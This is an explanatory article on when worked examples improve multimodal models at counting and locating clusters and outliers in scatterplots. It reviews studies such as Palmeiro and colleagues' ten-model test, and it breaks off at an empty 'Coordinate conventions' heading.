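# Few-shot versus zero-shot prompting for visual perception in multimodal models: when examples help and when they do not

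## What are zero-shot and few-shot prompting, and what does a perception test measure?

A multimodal model, which many papers call a vision-language model (VLM), is a language model that takes both images and text as input. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model only the question and its image, such as a scatterplot and a request to count its clusters. In few-shot prompting, the user first provides a handful of worked examples, each with an image, a question and the correct answer. Papers also call these examples demonstrations or shots. A prompt with one example is one-shot, and a prompt with dozens to thousands is many-shot. The examples do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Any change they cause in the model's answers is called in-context learning.

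Perception tasks have answers that a person can read off the image with little knowledge or reasoning, such as a count, a position or a colour. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) arranges nine tasks on a range from recognising attributes and counting objects to commonsense and temporal reasoning. Localisation means giving the position of something in an image, either as a point or as a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses an object.

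Scatterplots suit perception tests because the program that draws them can also record each point's position, so nobody has to label the plots by hand. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces FUGU, a set of 768 generated scatterplots with one to 16 points each and 3,968 questions about them. Each point in a plot has a unique combination of shape and colour, so a question can identify it in a few words. Counting the points and giving a point's position are close to pure perception. Another task, finding the mean, also requires arithmetic, so a wrong answer is harder to interpret because the error may lie in perception or in calculation.

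### How a picture enters a prompt

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next token from the vectors before it. Images must also be converted into vectors. In the common design, software cuts the image into small squares, a neural network called a vision encoder turns the squares into vectors, and the language model processes these vectors alongside those for the text.

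According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra covers an image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels and bills 1.2 tokens per patch. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels takes 1,024 patches and is billed as 1,229 tokens. A scatterplot of 600 × 600 pixels takes 361 patches, 19 in each direction, and is billed as 434 tokens. A dot six pixels wide covers less than 3% of one patch, so its exact position reaches the language model only if the encoder preserves it.

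Many interfaces also shrink large images before the model processes them. At one of OpenAI's detail settings, a 2048 × 2048 pixel image becomes 1600 × 1600, and a point 1,000 pixels from the left edge moves to about 781. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains how to map the pixel coordinates that its Claude models return onto the original image. An evaluator who skips this step will count correct answers as misses.

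An evaluator adds a worked example to the prompt as an earlier exchange between the user and the model. A chat model receives a list of messages that alternate between the two, and Anthropic's *Vision* shows how one user message can hold both an image and text, preferably with the image first. Because each request resends the whole history, the evaluator can invent an exchange in which the user sends a sample plot with a question and the model replies with the right answer. The real question follows as the newest message.

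Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, put this layout in symbols. Each example i consists of an image Iᵢ, a question or instruction Tᵢ and an answer Rᵢ. Leaving aside general instructions, the model computes

answer = model(I₁, T₁, R₁, …, Iₙ, Tₙ, Rₙ, I, T),

where I and T are the image and question that the evaluator wants answered. Zero-shot prompting is the case n = 0. The formula also shows what else an evaluator has to choose besides n, namely which examples to take and in what order.

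### One question in three forms

Suppose plot Q contains three clusters, and a model is asked, "Count the clusters in this scatterplot. Reply with a number in curly brackets, e.g. {4}." This question is adapted from one that *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)* (Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) used to test models on scatterplots. Plots A, B and C are sample plots with two, zero and five clusters.

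| Form | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Plot Q and the question |
| One-shot | Plot A, the question and the answer {2}; then plot Q and the question |
| Few-shot | Plot A, the question and {2}; plot B, the question and {0}; plot C, the question and {5}; then plot Q and the question |

The correct reply is always {3}. Each plot takes up 434 tokens, so the images take up 434 tokens in the zero-shot prompt and 1,736 in the few-shot prompt.

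The "{4}" in the question is a format hint, which specifies the form of the reply so that a script can find the number. A prompt with a format hint is still zero-shot, because the hint isn't paired with an image and doesn't explain what counts as a cluster. The hint matters because automatic scoring can reject a correct answer for its form. Huang and colleagues show a correct answer from the model OpenFlamingo that their exact-match scoring rejected because it had two words where the reference had one.

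"Few-shot" also has older meanings in computer vision. *Explaining few-shot prompting* (Rijo, 2026) traces the word "shot" to a 2006 paper on image recognition by Li Fei-Fei, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona, in which a shot was a training picture and a system learned a new category of object from one or a handful of them. In object counting, "few-shot" often describes a system that receives boxes drawn around a few sample objects and then counts everything similar in the same image. The boxes show what to count, but they don't provide a worked example with a separate image and its total, so few-shot scores from the counting literature are not comparable with those from a prompted multimodal model.

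Fine-tuning differs from both kinds of prompting because it changes a model's weights through further training. It can also use far more examples than a prompt of ordinary length could hold. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) compares four models, used zero-shot, with a version of one of them, Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned on 22,285 charts.

### How perception tests keep score

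Accuracy is the share of answers that are exactly right. If five plots have 3, 0, 2, 5 and 1 outliers and a model answers 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1, three of the five answers are right, so accuracy is 60%. When the model picks from a list, random guessing gives a baseline accuracy. Dogan and colleagues offer two to four options per question, so their baseline is between 25% and 50%.

Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average distance between the model's count and the true count. In the same example, the errors are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the MAE is 2/5 = 0.4. If the model had answered 40 instead of 4 for the fourth plot, accuracy would still be 60%, but the MAE would rise to 36/5 = 7.2. A model can therefore have acceptable accuracy even when a few of its answers are far off.

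When the answer is a list of objects, evaluators use precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the model listed. Suppose a plot has four outliers and the model lists five points, three of which match. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. Some papers combine the two into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67 here. A model can raise recall by listing almost every point in the plot, but this lowers precision. If a plot has no outliers, recall is 0/0, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to score an empty list.

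Scoring a list of objects requires a rule for when a listed object "matches" a real one. For boxes, the usual rule sets a threshold on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is a square of 100 × 100 pixels and the model's box is the same square shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. That passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails the 0.75 threshold that Palmeiro and colleagues chose. Even a 15-pixel shift would fail at 0.75.

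A perception test scores a predicted point by its distance from the correct location. If an outlier lies at (300, 400) and the model answers (303, 404), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. An answer of (309, 412) is 15 pixels off. Palmeiro and colleagues accept up to 10 pixels, under 2% of the width of a 600-pixel plot, so the first answer counts as correct and the second scores no better than a point in the wrong corner. A localisation score therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it. *CelloAI Benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar tolerance to outliers in a histogram.

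Few-shot tests also need to keep test images out of the worked examples, because each example includes its answer. Dogan and colleagues pick 250 test questions for each task and draw the examples from the rest.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4V

The current use of these terms comes from work on text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They defined few-shot as giving as many demonstrations as fit in the model's 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what form of answer the questioner wants. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash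 leaves open what the table should include. But they also thought one-shot, or sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people.

Two years later, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to images. The DeepMind model joined a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. A connecting network condensed each image into 64 visual tokens, and new layers inside the language model used these tokens. For training, the team collected 43 million web pages on which images and text alternate, much as they do in a few-shot prompt. Without these pages, the overall score of the smallest Flamingo model fell from 70.7 to 53.4.

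On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the largest Flamingo model scored 56.3% zero-shot, 63.1% with four worked examples and 67.6% with 32. It gained less on STAR, a set of questions about videos, where it scored 39.7%, 42.4% and 42.2% in the same three settings. Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompt included two examples from the task with their images left out, which showed the model the form of an answer. The zero-shot scores are therefore somewhat higher than a bare instruction would produce, and the measured gains come from adding images and further examples.

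In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely known model with vision, a speedometer that a person would read as about 9 miles per hour. GPT-4V answered 22, 30, 40 and 40 to four zero-shot prompts, some of which included detailed instructions for reading the dial. With one worked example, it answered 71 or 49, depending on the example. With both examples, it answered 9.

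They repeated the exercise with a line chart of petrol prices, asking which year had the highest average price in June. With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4V chose 2021 and cited a price that the chart highlighted for another reason. With one example, it chose 2023, although the data ended in January of that year. With two examples, it gave the correct year, 2022.

These results are only suggestive, because each comes from a single picture, Yang and colleagues selected the cases, and they left measuring the size of the gain to later studies. Their worked examples included a few sentences of reasoning as well as the answer, and GPT-4V's replies follow those sentences closely. One example described a needle close to 30 "but not quite 30 yet", and GPT-4V used the same construction in both its wrong answer of 49 and its right answer of 9. In the petrol chart, the one-shot and two-shot replies assign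 opposite colours to 2019 and 2020, so at least one of them misread the legend. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the model read the whole chart correctly.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model may fail a perception test because it cannot see what the question is about or because the prompt was poorly worded. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V to count the apples in a photograph of 11, and it answered 12. Telling it to "think step-by-step" did not help. When asked to count row by row, it gave the right total but got the rows wrong, and a more detailed version of that prompt produced 15. It got both the rows and the total right only when the prompt described it as an expert in counting and asked it to be sure of the answer. An evaluator who tried only the first prompt would conclude that GPT-4V could not count 11 apples. However, rewording the prompt until the answer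 is right requires already knowing the answer, and may reward luck.

Models may have real limits of vision. OpenAI warns developers that its models may give only approximate counts and struggle with precise localisation. A prompt's wording can also leave the task unclear. Huang and colleagues distinguish tasks that an instruction fully defines from tasks that make sense only after someone has seen examples. Even counting clusters, which seems well defined, becomes ambiguous when two clusters touch. How far a point must be from the rest to count as an outlier is also a matter of convention.

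Some tests try to separate the two causes. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) presents the same odd-one-out problem, about shapes or colours, in words and as a picture. A model that solves the version in words but fails the picture evidently understands the task but has trouble extracting information from the image or using it. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) describes PrACo, a benchmark that checks whether a model understands which object to count.

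An easier check is to test the same model on the same images with and without worked examples. If the score rises sharply with examples, the zero-shot result understated what the model could do with those images, though we can't tell from the rise alone what the examples supplied. If the score doesn't change, poor vision becomes a more likely explanation, but the examples may also have been unhelpful. Palmeiro and colleagues ran this comparison on ten models.

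## How much do examples help models count and locate things in charts?

In July and August 2025, Palmeiro and colleagues tested how well ten OpenAI and Google models could find clusters and outliers from images of scatterplots alone. They used 1,725 scatterplots and five tasks, and gave the models zero, one or six worked examples. With six examples, some models counted clusters correctly about twice as often as with none, while one model didn't improve at all. Scores for locating clusters and outliers were lower and are harder to interpret, partly because many of the plots contain nothing to locate.

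### The plots, tasks and models

Six generators produced the full dataset's 371 samples, each a set of points. Drawing each sample in 17 chart designs and three sizes gives 18,921 images. The test used 115 of the samples, all at the largest size (about 600 pixels across for a square plot). The six worked examples came from the same dataset.

| Type of data | Samples in the dataset | Samples in the test | Worked examples |
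|---|---|---|---|
| Round clusters | 60 | 25 | 1 |
| Round clusters with background noise | 60 | 25 | 1 |
| Round clusters with outliers | 54 | 50 | 2 |
| Random scatter | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Relationships, such as a line or curve | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Clusters in geometric shapes | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 371 | 115 | 6 |

When a sample has outliers, they make up 0.1% to 1% of the points and lie far enough from the clusters that a person would clearly want to report them.

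Palmeiro and colleagues drew each test sample in 15 designs, for a total of 1,725 plots. The designs include a default, a dark version, and others that vary the aspect ratio, the size and opacity of the points, the colours, and whether the axes are visible. The correct count for a sample is the same in every design.

The model counts clusters in one task and outliers in another. In the other three, it draws a box around each cluster, gives the centre of each cluster, or gives the position of each outlier. Even the zero-shot prompts include a format hint and, for the location tasks, an explanation of the coordinates, so any gain from examples is an improvement on fairly complete instructions.

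The "ten models" are really nine, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested twice, once answering directly and once with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also reasoned before answering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano answered directly. Each model received each plot once for every combination of task and prompt. This took 258,750 requests and cost about $666.

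### Counting clusters

Examples had very different effects on different models, as these three accuracy scores show.

| Model | No examples | One example | Six examples | Change from none to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.6% | 75.5% | 90.2% | +45.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.6% | 56.2% | 95.7% | +49.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.6% | −0.4 points |

Without examples, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, scores more than ten points higher than the other two, but with six examples it scores more than 30 points lower than both.

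With six examples, o3 was the best model, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.03. Each wrong count adds at least 1 to the total error, so o3 miscounted at most about 3% of the plots. On the default design, it was right on 114 of 115 plots. It did worst on the design that showed only the points, without axes, where it was right on 104 of 115.

Giving one example was much less reliable than giving six. Four of the ten models, including GPT-4.1 nano, counted clusters less accurately with one example than with none. The highest MAE for this task, 1.46, came from Flash-Lite with reasoning when it was given one example.

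Some of the errors with one example come from plots without clusters, where the correct answer is zero. Flash and Flash-Lite were right on fewer than 1% of these plots when given one example. With six examples, Flash, GPT-4.1 and o3 were right on all of them. The six examples include two plots without clusters, the random scatter and the relationship, whereas a single example can show only one kind of plot.

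Learning when to answer "0" cannot explain most of the models' gain. Going by the generators, 15 of the 115 data samples (13.0% of the test) have no clusters. A model that got all of these plots wrong without examples and all of them right with six examples would gain 13.0 points. GPT-4o gained 45.6 points, so plots without clusters can account for at most 29% of its improvement. For Flash, the limit is 27%.

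The examples made GPT-4o much better at counting clusters in plots that had them. With no examples, it was right on fewer than 1% of the plots without clusters, so nearly all of its 44.6% overall accuracy came from plots with clusters, where it was right an estimated 51% of the time. With six examples, even if it got every plot without clusters right, its accuracy on plots with clusters was (90.2 − 13.0) / 87.0, or about 89%. Flash reached about 95% on these plots.

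The chart's design affected accuracy far less than the prompt did. Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy was 66.9% on the default design. It rose to 69.4% when the points were more transparent, and fell to 62.0% when they had random colours and to 62.3% when the chart had an aspect ratio of 21:9. Giving each cluster its own colour had no significant effect, which is surprising because a model could then have counted colours instead of clusters.

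### Counting outliers

The ranking changes when the task is to count outliers. With six examples, o3 was the least accurate of the ten models, although it was the best at counting clusters. Flash did best, with an accuracy of 86.67% with one example and 90.49% with six.

These scores need a different baseline, 56.5%, which is the score from always answering "0". Only the 50 samples from the outlier generator should contain outliers, so the correct answer is zero for the other 65 of the 115 samples.

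Flash did much better than that. With either one or six examples, it was right on every plot without outliers. Assuming there were 975 such plots (65 samples in 15 designs), 520 of its 1,495 correct answers with one example came from the 750 plots with outliers, as did 586 of its 1,561 correct answers with six examples. Its accuracy on plots with outliers was therefore about 69% with one example and 78% with six.

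For other models, more of the gain could come from plots without outliers. The lowest accuracy on these plots for any model and prompt was 50.89%, for o4-mini without examples. An increase from there to 100% would have raised o4-mini's overall accuracy by about 28 points, more than twice the limit for cluster counting, even if the model had not improved at counting outliers on the other plots.

Some models were also wrong by a wide margin. GPT-4o had an MAE of 0.29 with six examples, but o4-mini's reached 18.54, which Palmeiro and colleagues call much higher than expected for plots with so few outliers. One possible reason is that 25 of the data samples contain background noise, stray points outside the clusters that a model could reasonably count as outliers even though the generator does not label them that way. If all of o4-mini's error came from the 375 noisy plots, its count would be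 off by an average of about 85 points on each. A breakdown of the errors by type of data would show whether the noise explains this result and o3's poor one.

### Locating clusters

Models that could count clusters often could not locate them precisely. Recall at thresholds of 0.75 intersection over union (IoU) for boxes and 10 pixels for centres generally rose with examples. Even with six examples, though, it mostly stayed near or below 20% on both tasks, and no model passed 25% with any prompt.

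The low scores for boxes partly reflect the strict threshold. When Palmeiro and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, o3's recall with six examples was 50.26%. So for at least a quarter of the clusters, o3 drew a box that was roughly right but failed the stricter test. Relaxing the limit for centres from 10 to 20 pixels made little difference. A box can pass the 0.5 threshold even when its centre is too far off. For example, if a cluster is 150 pixels wide and the model's box is shifted 30 pixels to the side, the IoU is 0.67, but the centre is outside even the 20-pixel limit.

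Other work has also found that models can use roughly the right part of a chart but often get the exact value wrong. In *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked two open models for values in 100 bar charts. They divided each chart into 144 regions and blanked them out one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. InternVL2 relied on the relevant regions in 86 charts but gave the correct value in only 52 of those. The smaller Phi-3.5-Vision relied on the relevant regions in 80 charts and gave the correct value in 29 of them.

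Both models did much better when the values were printed on the bars. InternVL2 then relied on the right regions in 92 charts and gave the right value in 79 of them. GPT-4o's accuracy on scatterplots similarly fell from 75.1% with printed values to 41.2% without them, across ten kinds of question. Reading a value off an axis differs from giving a position in pixels, but both require turning a rough location into a precise number.

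Plots without clusters matter more here than they did for counting. The correct response to these plots is an empty list. When asked to locate cluster centres, five of the seven OpenAI models scored as low as 0% on them with zero or one example. With six examples, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Flash returned an empty list at least 98% of the time across the location tasks. If empty lists earned full marks, learning to give them could raise a model's recall by up to 13 points. If 13 points of a final recall of 20% came from empty lists, the model's recall on plots with clusters would be only about 8%.

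### Locating outliers

A predicted position again counted as correct only if it was within 10 pixels of the true one. Recall was higher for outliers than for clusters, and all ten models did better with six examples than with none.

| Model | No examples | One example | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.71% | 17.35% | 47.56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.31% | 16.43% | 40.22% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4.08% | 24.86% | 42.16% |
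| GPT-4o | 9.89% | 50.06% | 56.83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.85% | 37.08% | 40.88% |
| o3 | 24.77% | 37.45% | 38.13% |
| o4-mini | 7.88% | 15.13% | 36.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.05% | 45.15% | 65.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 32.19% | 37.34% | 38.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 17.69% | 33.16% | 26.75% |

Average recall across the ten models was 18% with no examples, 31% with one and 43% with six. The gains from six examples ranged from 7 points for Flash-Lite to 47 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 nano, which gained nothing at counting clusters, gained 38 points here, so it can use examples on at least some tasks. More examples were not always better. GPT-4.1 lost 20 points with one example but gained 30 with six, and Flash-Lite with reasoning did better with one example than with six.

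It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from locating outliers better. More than half of the plots have no outliers, so their recall is undefined (0/0). Palmeiro and colleagues averaged recall over individual plots but don't explain how they scored these plots. They can't have scored them as zero, because three models exceeded 43.5%, the highest average possible under that scoring.

If the table's average excludes plots without outliers, Flash located nearly two-thirds of the outliers, which would be a good result at a tolerance of 10 pixels.

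If a correct empty list earned full marks, a program that always returned an empty list would have a recall of 56.5%, and only two of the 30 scores in the table are higher. Flash's recall on the plots that do contain outliers would be about 20%, assuming it returned an empty list for all the others. GPT-4o's would be between 1% and 3%. In that case, the models mostly learned from the examples when to return an empty list.

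The published figures don't clearly favour either reading. GPT-4o's score of 56.83% is suspiciously close to what a program that reported nothing would get. But if GPT-4.1 gave the correct empty list at least 98% of the time on this task, full marks for those lists would have put its recall above 55%, and its recall was 47.56%. The scores for individual plots would settle the question.

There is better evidence that models without examples tend to list outliers that they don't report when asked for a count. Palmeiro and colleagues checked how often a model's count matched the number of items it listed for the same plot. For GPT-4.1 mini without examples, the outlier count matched the list on only 24.39% of plots. Yet it must have correctly counted zero outliers on at least 29% of all plots, since every model was right on at least 50.89% of the plots without outliers. So on some plots, GPT-4.1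 mini answered that there were no outliers but didn't return an empty list when asked to identify each one.

Examples made some models more consistent. With six examples, o3 and GPT-4.1 gave the same number of clusters when counting them as when listing them on more than 90% of plots. Across all models and prompts, the two numbers matched on average 61.4% of the time for clusters and 57.7% for outliers.

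### Did examples help every model on every task?

Palmeiro and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting because it "consistently outperformed zero-shot prompting across all models and tasks", but their results include two exceptions. GPT-4.1 nano was slightly less accurate at counting clusters with six examples than with none, and Flash-Lite was less accurate at counting outliers.

The first exception, GPT-4.1 nano's drop of 0.4 points, is too small to count as harm. It amounts to about seven of the 1,725 plots, and the plots are not independent, because each set of points appears 15 times. If a model responded the same way to all 15 versions, the test would in effect have only 115 questions, and the margin of error on a score of 57% would be about nine points either way. With 1,725 independent questions, it would be just over two points. The true margin lies somewhere between these, and the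 drop is smaller than either. The gains of GPT-4o and Flash are far larger than both.

The recommendation is a sound rule of thumb for these models, but anyone planning to use a small model should first test it on their task. A few examples add only modest overhead, and Palmeiro and colleagues suggest looking for the best number of examples for each task.

### Unusable responses

Some of the improvement could come from fewer unusable responses. Palmeiro and colleagues extracted the numbers and coordinates from each response automatically. They report that the share of valid responses ranged from 70.2% to 99.95% for OpenAI's models and from 76.52% to 91.91% for Google's. At 70.2%, about 7,700 of 25,875 responses were unusable.

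They don't state how they scored these responses. If they counted them as wrong, the examples could raise a model's score just by showing it how to write an answer that the script could read. If they excluded these responses, a model's score would depend on which plots it failed to answer properly, and that could differ between prompts.

Some of the published averages probably leave out at least some unusable responses. The average accuracy for counting clusters on the default design is 66.94%, and it should cover 3,450 responses, from ten models with three prompts and 115 plots. No whole number of correct answers out of 3,450 gives that figure, since 2,309 would be 66.93% and 2,310 would be 66.96%. Three of the four other designs with published averages have the same problem. Flash's two scores for counting outliers, however, correspond exactly to 1,495 and 1,561 correct answers out of 1,725,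 so those averages seem to include every plot.

Unusable responses can't explain the whole effect, however. No OpenAI model had more than about 13 of them across all tasks and prompts, yet every OpenAI model gained at least nine points at locating outliers.

Valid responses don't guarantee a better score, either. In *Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models* (2026), open models had to classify images of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into ten types. Between 88% and 100% of responses to a short prompt were invalid. A prompt that listed the types and the required format reduced this to zero for three of the four models, but they still did about as badly as random guessing.

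### One set of examples

All the results with six examples depend on the same six plots. Palmeiro and colleagues drew them at random, one for each type of data in the test plus a second one with outliers. They didn't repeat the test with other sets, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the number of examples and how much from the particular plots. The results with one example are even less certain, because a single plot may be unusually helpful or misleading. Four models got worse at counting clusters after seeing one plot, but this may be due more to that plot than to one-shot prompting.

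*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has a stronger design. The researchers tested seven prompt sizes, from zero to 32 examples. For each size above zero, they drew ten sets of examples per task and setting, and reported the average accuracy and how much it varied between sets. They also balanced the correct answers within each set where possible, so a model couldn't gain accuracy just by learning which answer was most common.

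The Feedzai examples have a somewhat different mix of answers from the test. Two of the six examples have no clusters, compared with 13% of the test plots, and four have no outliers, compared with 57%. A model that copied these proportions would answer "0" too often when counting clusters. The mismatch doesn't seem to have hurt the best models, which were nearly always right on plots with clusters too.

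### Could the examples have given away answers?

Because the same points appear in many designs, a test plot could in principle show a worked example's data in another colour or shape. A model could then copy the answer from the prompt. Palmeiro and colleagues say they picked the examples from the complete dataset before sampling the test plots, but they do not say whether they removed the examples' data samples from the pool.

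The test seems to have excluded the samples used as examples. The dataset has eight samples of random scatter and nine of relationships. One of each kind was used as an example, and the test used seven and eight, which would be all the samples left. Without this exclusion, some overlap would have been almost certain, because the test used 50 of the 54 samples with outliers. These counts don't prove that the examples were excluded, but there is no positive evidence of any overlap.

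Copied answers could add at most about five points to a score, because six data samples in 15 designs make 90 plots, or 5.2% of the test. With one example, the limit is less than one point, but GPT-4o gained 31 points at counting clusters from its first example alone.

Listing the six examples alongside the 115 test samples would show whether any overlap. Feedzai's *Code* page links to a public repository with the dataset and the program that generates it, so other researchers can also build a new test set that avoids any overlap.

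### Newer models

All the models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and no repeat on 2026 models appears to have been published. As of September 2026, Feedzai's page lists the dataset but no later results. *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with no examples to prompts with three, but it gives the models the charts as text tables, so they did not have to read images.

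The closest recent evidence comes from bluffbench2, a test by the data analysis software company Posit (2026), though Posit doesn't present it as a test of worked examples. A model carries out an ordinary-looking analysis in which a plot contains something odd, and is scored on whether it mentions the oddity. The best scores in July 2026, from Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were 16%. Posit warns against concluding that models see plots badly, because the oddities are subtle and models consistently point them out when they are slightly more pronounced. The scores also depend on whether a model reports a problem without being asked.

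Repeating the Feedzai test would probably teach us little about counting clusters, because o3's score was already nearly perfect in 2025. Testing how well models locate clusters and outliers would be more informative, especially if the researchers reported results separately for plots that contain none.

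## What does a worked example give the model?

Six worked examples doubled GPT-4o's accuracy at counting clusters, but the scores don't show why. The examples may have helped the model see the plots better, or they may only have given it information missing from the question. An example can supply at least five things, and each would affect the results differently.

| What an example may supply | In a scatterplot test | Result that would reveal it |
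|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Reply "{3}", not "three clusters" | The gain disappears when a lenient judge scores the responses |
| Meaning of a vague term | Two touching clusters count as two | A written definition gives the same gain |
| Coordinate convention | x before y, from 0 to 1000 | Many zero-shot answers become right when a script reads them under another convention |
| Likely range of answers | Counts run from zero to six | The gain survives when the answers trade places among the examples |
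| Better reading of the image | Separating faint or crowded points | The gain survives when the zero-shot prompt already states everything above |

Palmeiro and colleagues specified the format and the coordinates in their zero-shot prompts, but they did not define "cluster" or "outlier" or warn the model that a plot might contain none. A model that reported clusters in a random scatter may have been using a looser definition rather than misreading the plot.

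### Questions that need examples

Huang and colleagues distinguish tasks that are well defined without examples from tasks that are not, and the meaning of a few-shot gain depends on which kind the task is. For example, a model that has to name objects with invented words would fail zero-shot even with perfect vision.

*VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) has ten tasks, most of which depend on examples in this way. In one, the model sees pictures of two kinds of object labelled with made-up names, such as "dax" and "perpo", and must name the object in a new picture. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 0% without examples and 98.7% with the number of examples that worked best for it, while GPT-4V rose from 0% to 78%. When the objects had their ordinary names, GPT-4V rose from 48% to 90%.

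In another task, the model receives a scene of simple shapes and a property, such as a colour, and has to work out from the examples that it should count the objects with that property. With examples, accuracy rose from 6% to 42% for GPT-4V and from 6% to 63.2% for the best model, InternLM-XComposer2.5. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed question would let a model attempt this task without examples, so much of the gain could come from learning that the task is to count.

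The remaining errors are more informative about vision. Even at its best, the leading model got more than a third of the scenes wrong. When Zong and colleagues replaced the pictures with written lists of the objects, accuracy rose faster and more steadily as they added examples. This suggests trouble extracting the objects from the image, although the lists also had the advantage of using far fewer tokens.

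Counting clusters and outliers is well defined on some plots, but not on those with touching clusters or background noise. An evaluator could sort the plots by ambiguity before running the test. If examples help mainly on the ambiguous plots, the examples are probably showing the model what counts as a cluster or an outlier.

### Answer format

When questions are well defined, nearly all of the gain from examples can come from showing the model the answer format. Zong and colleagues tested six models on two sets of image questions, MathVista and VizWiz, and on photo captioning. Under the usual scoring, some models improved as the number of examples grew. They then had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and had GPT-3.5 grade the captions from 1 to 10. Under this scoring, zero-shot scores were higher and adding examples gave almost no benefit.

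Some questions in VizWiz, for instance, have no answer, and exact matching gives a model no credit for "I don't know" when the reference is "Unanswerable". One example answered "Unanswerable" fixes this by showing the model which word to use.

Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the source of the examples. They tested two older open models, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2, on OK-VQA, which requires common knowledge, and TextVQA, which is about text in photographs. The examples came either from the same dataset as the question or from the other one. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the same dataset, but the models usually gained little or nothing from examples from the other dataset.

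Both sets of examples show how to answer a question about a photograph, so a model learning this skill should have gained from either. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenFlamingo learned only the format. But examples from the same dataset as the test questions also resemble them in subject, so the two sets may differ in more than format.

In some failures, the models simply repeated an example's answer for a new question. Copying can also raise a score. Huang and colleagues found that within a dataset, where similar questions often share an answer, choosing the examples most similar to the test question worked better than choosing them at random. Across datasets, it worked worse than random choice. In a counting test, an evaluator can check for copying by changing the counts in the examples and seeing whether the model's wrong answers change with them.

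A bare answer may contain too little for a model to learn from, so Huang and colleagues tested examples that included written reasoning. They compared open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Llama 3.2 families with versions trained to reason, and also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash both ways. The models that answered directly got examples with answers only, and the reasoning versions got examples with reasoning. On three datasets of reasoning questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the best few-shot score beat the zero-shot score in 7 of 21 comparisons with bare answers and in 8 of 21 with reasoning. The largest gain was 3.3 points, even though each few-shot score was the best of four prompt sizes.

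The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered little. When Huang and colleagues removed examples with wrong answers or supplied correct explanations to two of the reasoning models, no score changed by more than 2.5 points.

On OK-VQA, which was scored by string matching, 10 of the 12 models improved with examples. Llama 3.2 gained the most, rising from 20.1% to 44.0%, but it gained no more than 1.3 points on any dataset scored by a judge. Learning the answer format from the examples would produce this pattern, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

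Examples in the wrong format can lower a model's score. LLaVA-CoT, the reasoning version of Llama 3.2, scored 56.3% on one of the reasoning datasets without examples and 42.3% with eight examples that had only answers. Adding reasoning to those examples raised the score to 51.0%, still below the zero-shot result.

None of these tests involves counting, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A lenient judge also can't make a wrong count correct, so these results don't explain GPT-4o's gain on clusters.

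Still, the layout of an answer can affect a count even when the model has identified every object. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to list every shape in crowded artificial scenes and state a total for each type. In one scene, GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes, but its totals added up to 188. Across 50 scenes, it produced 20 perfect lists but gave wrong totals with 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 perfect lists and gave wrong totals with all of them.

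When the prompt asked the model to list the objects first and a program then counted the entries, the counting error fell by 85.2% for GPT-6.1 and 98.8% for Sonnet 5.5. This took one request per image and no solved examples. The change was small on photographs with one type of object. A worked example that happened to list the objects before giving the total might produce a similar improvement, which an evaluator could easily mistake for better vision.

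### Coordinate conventions

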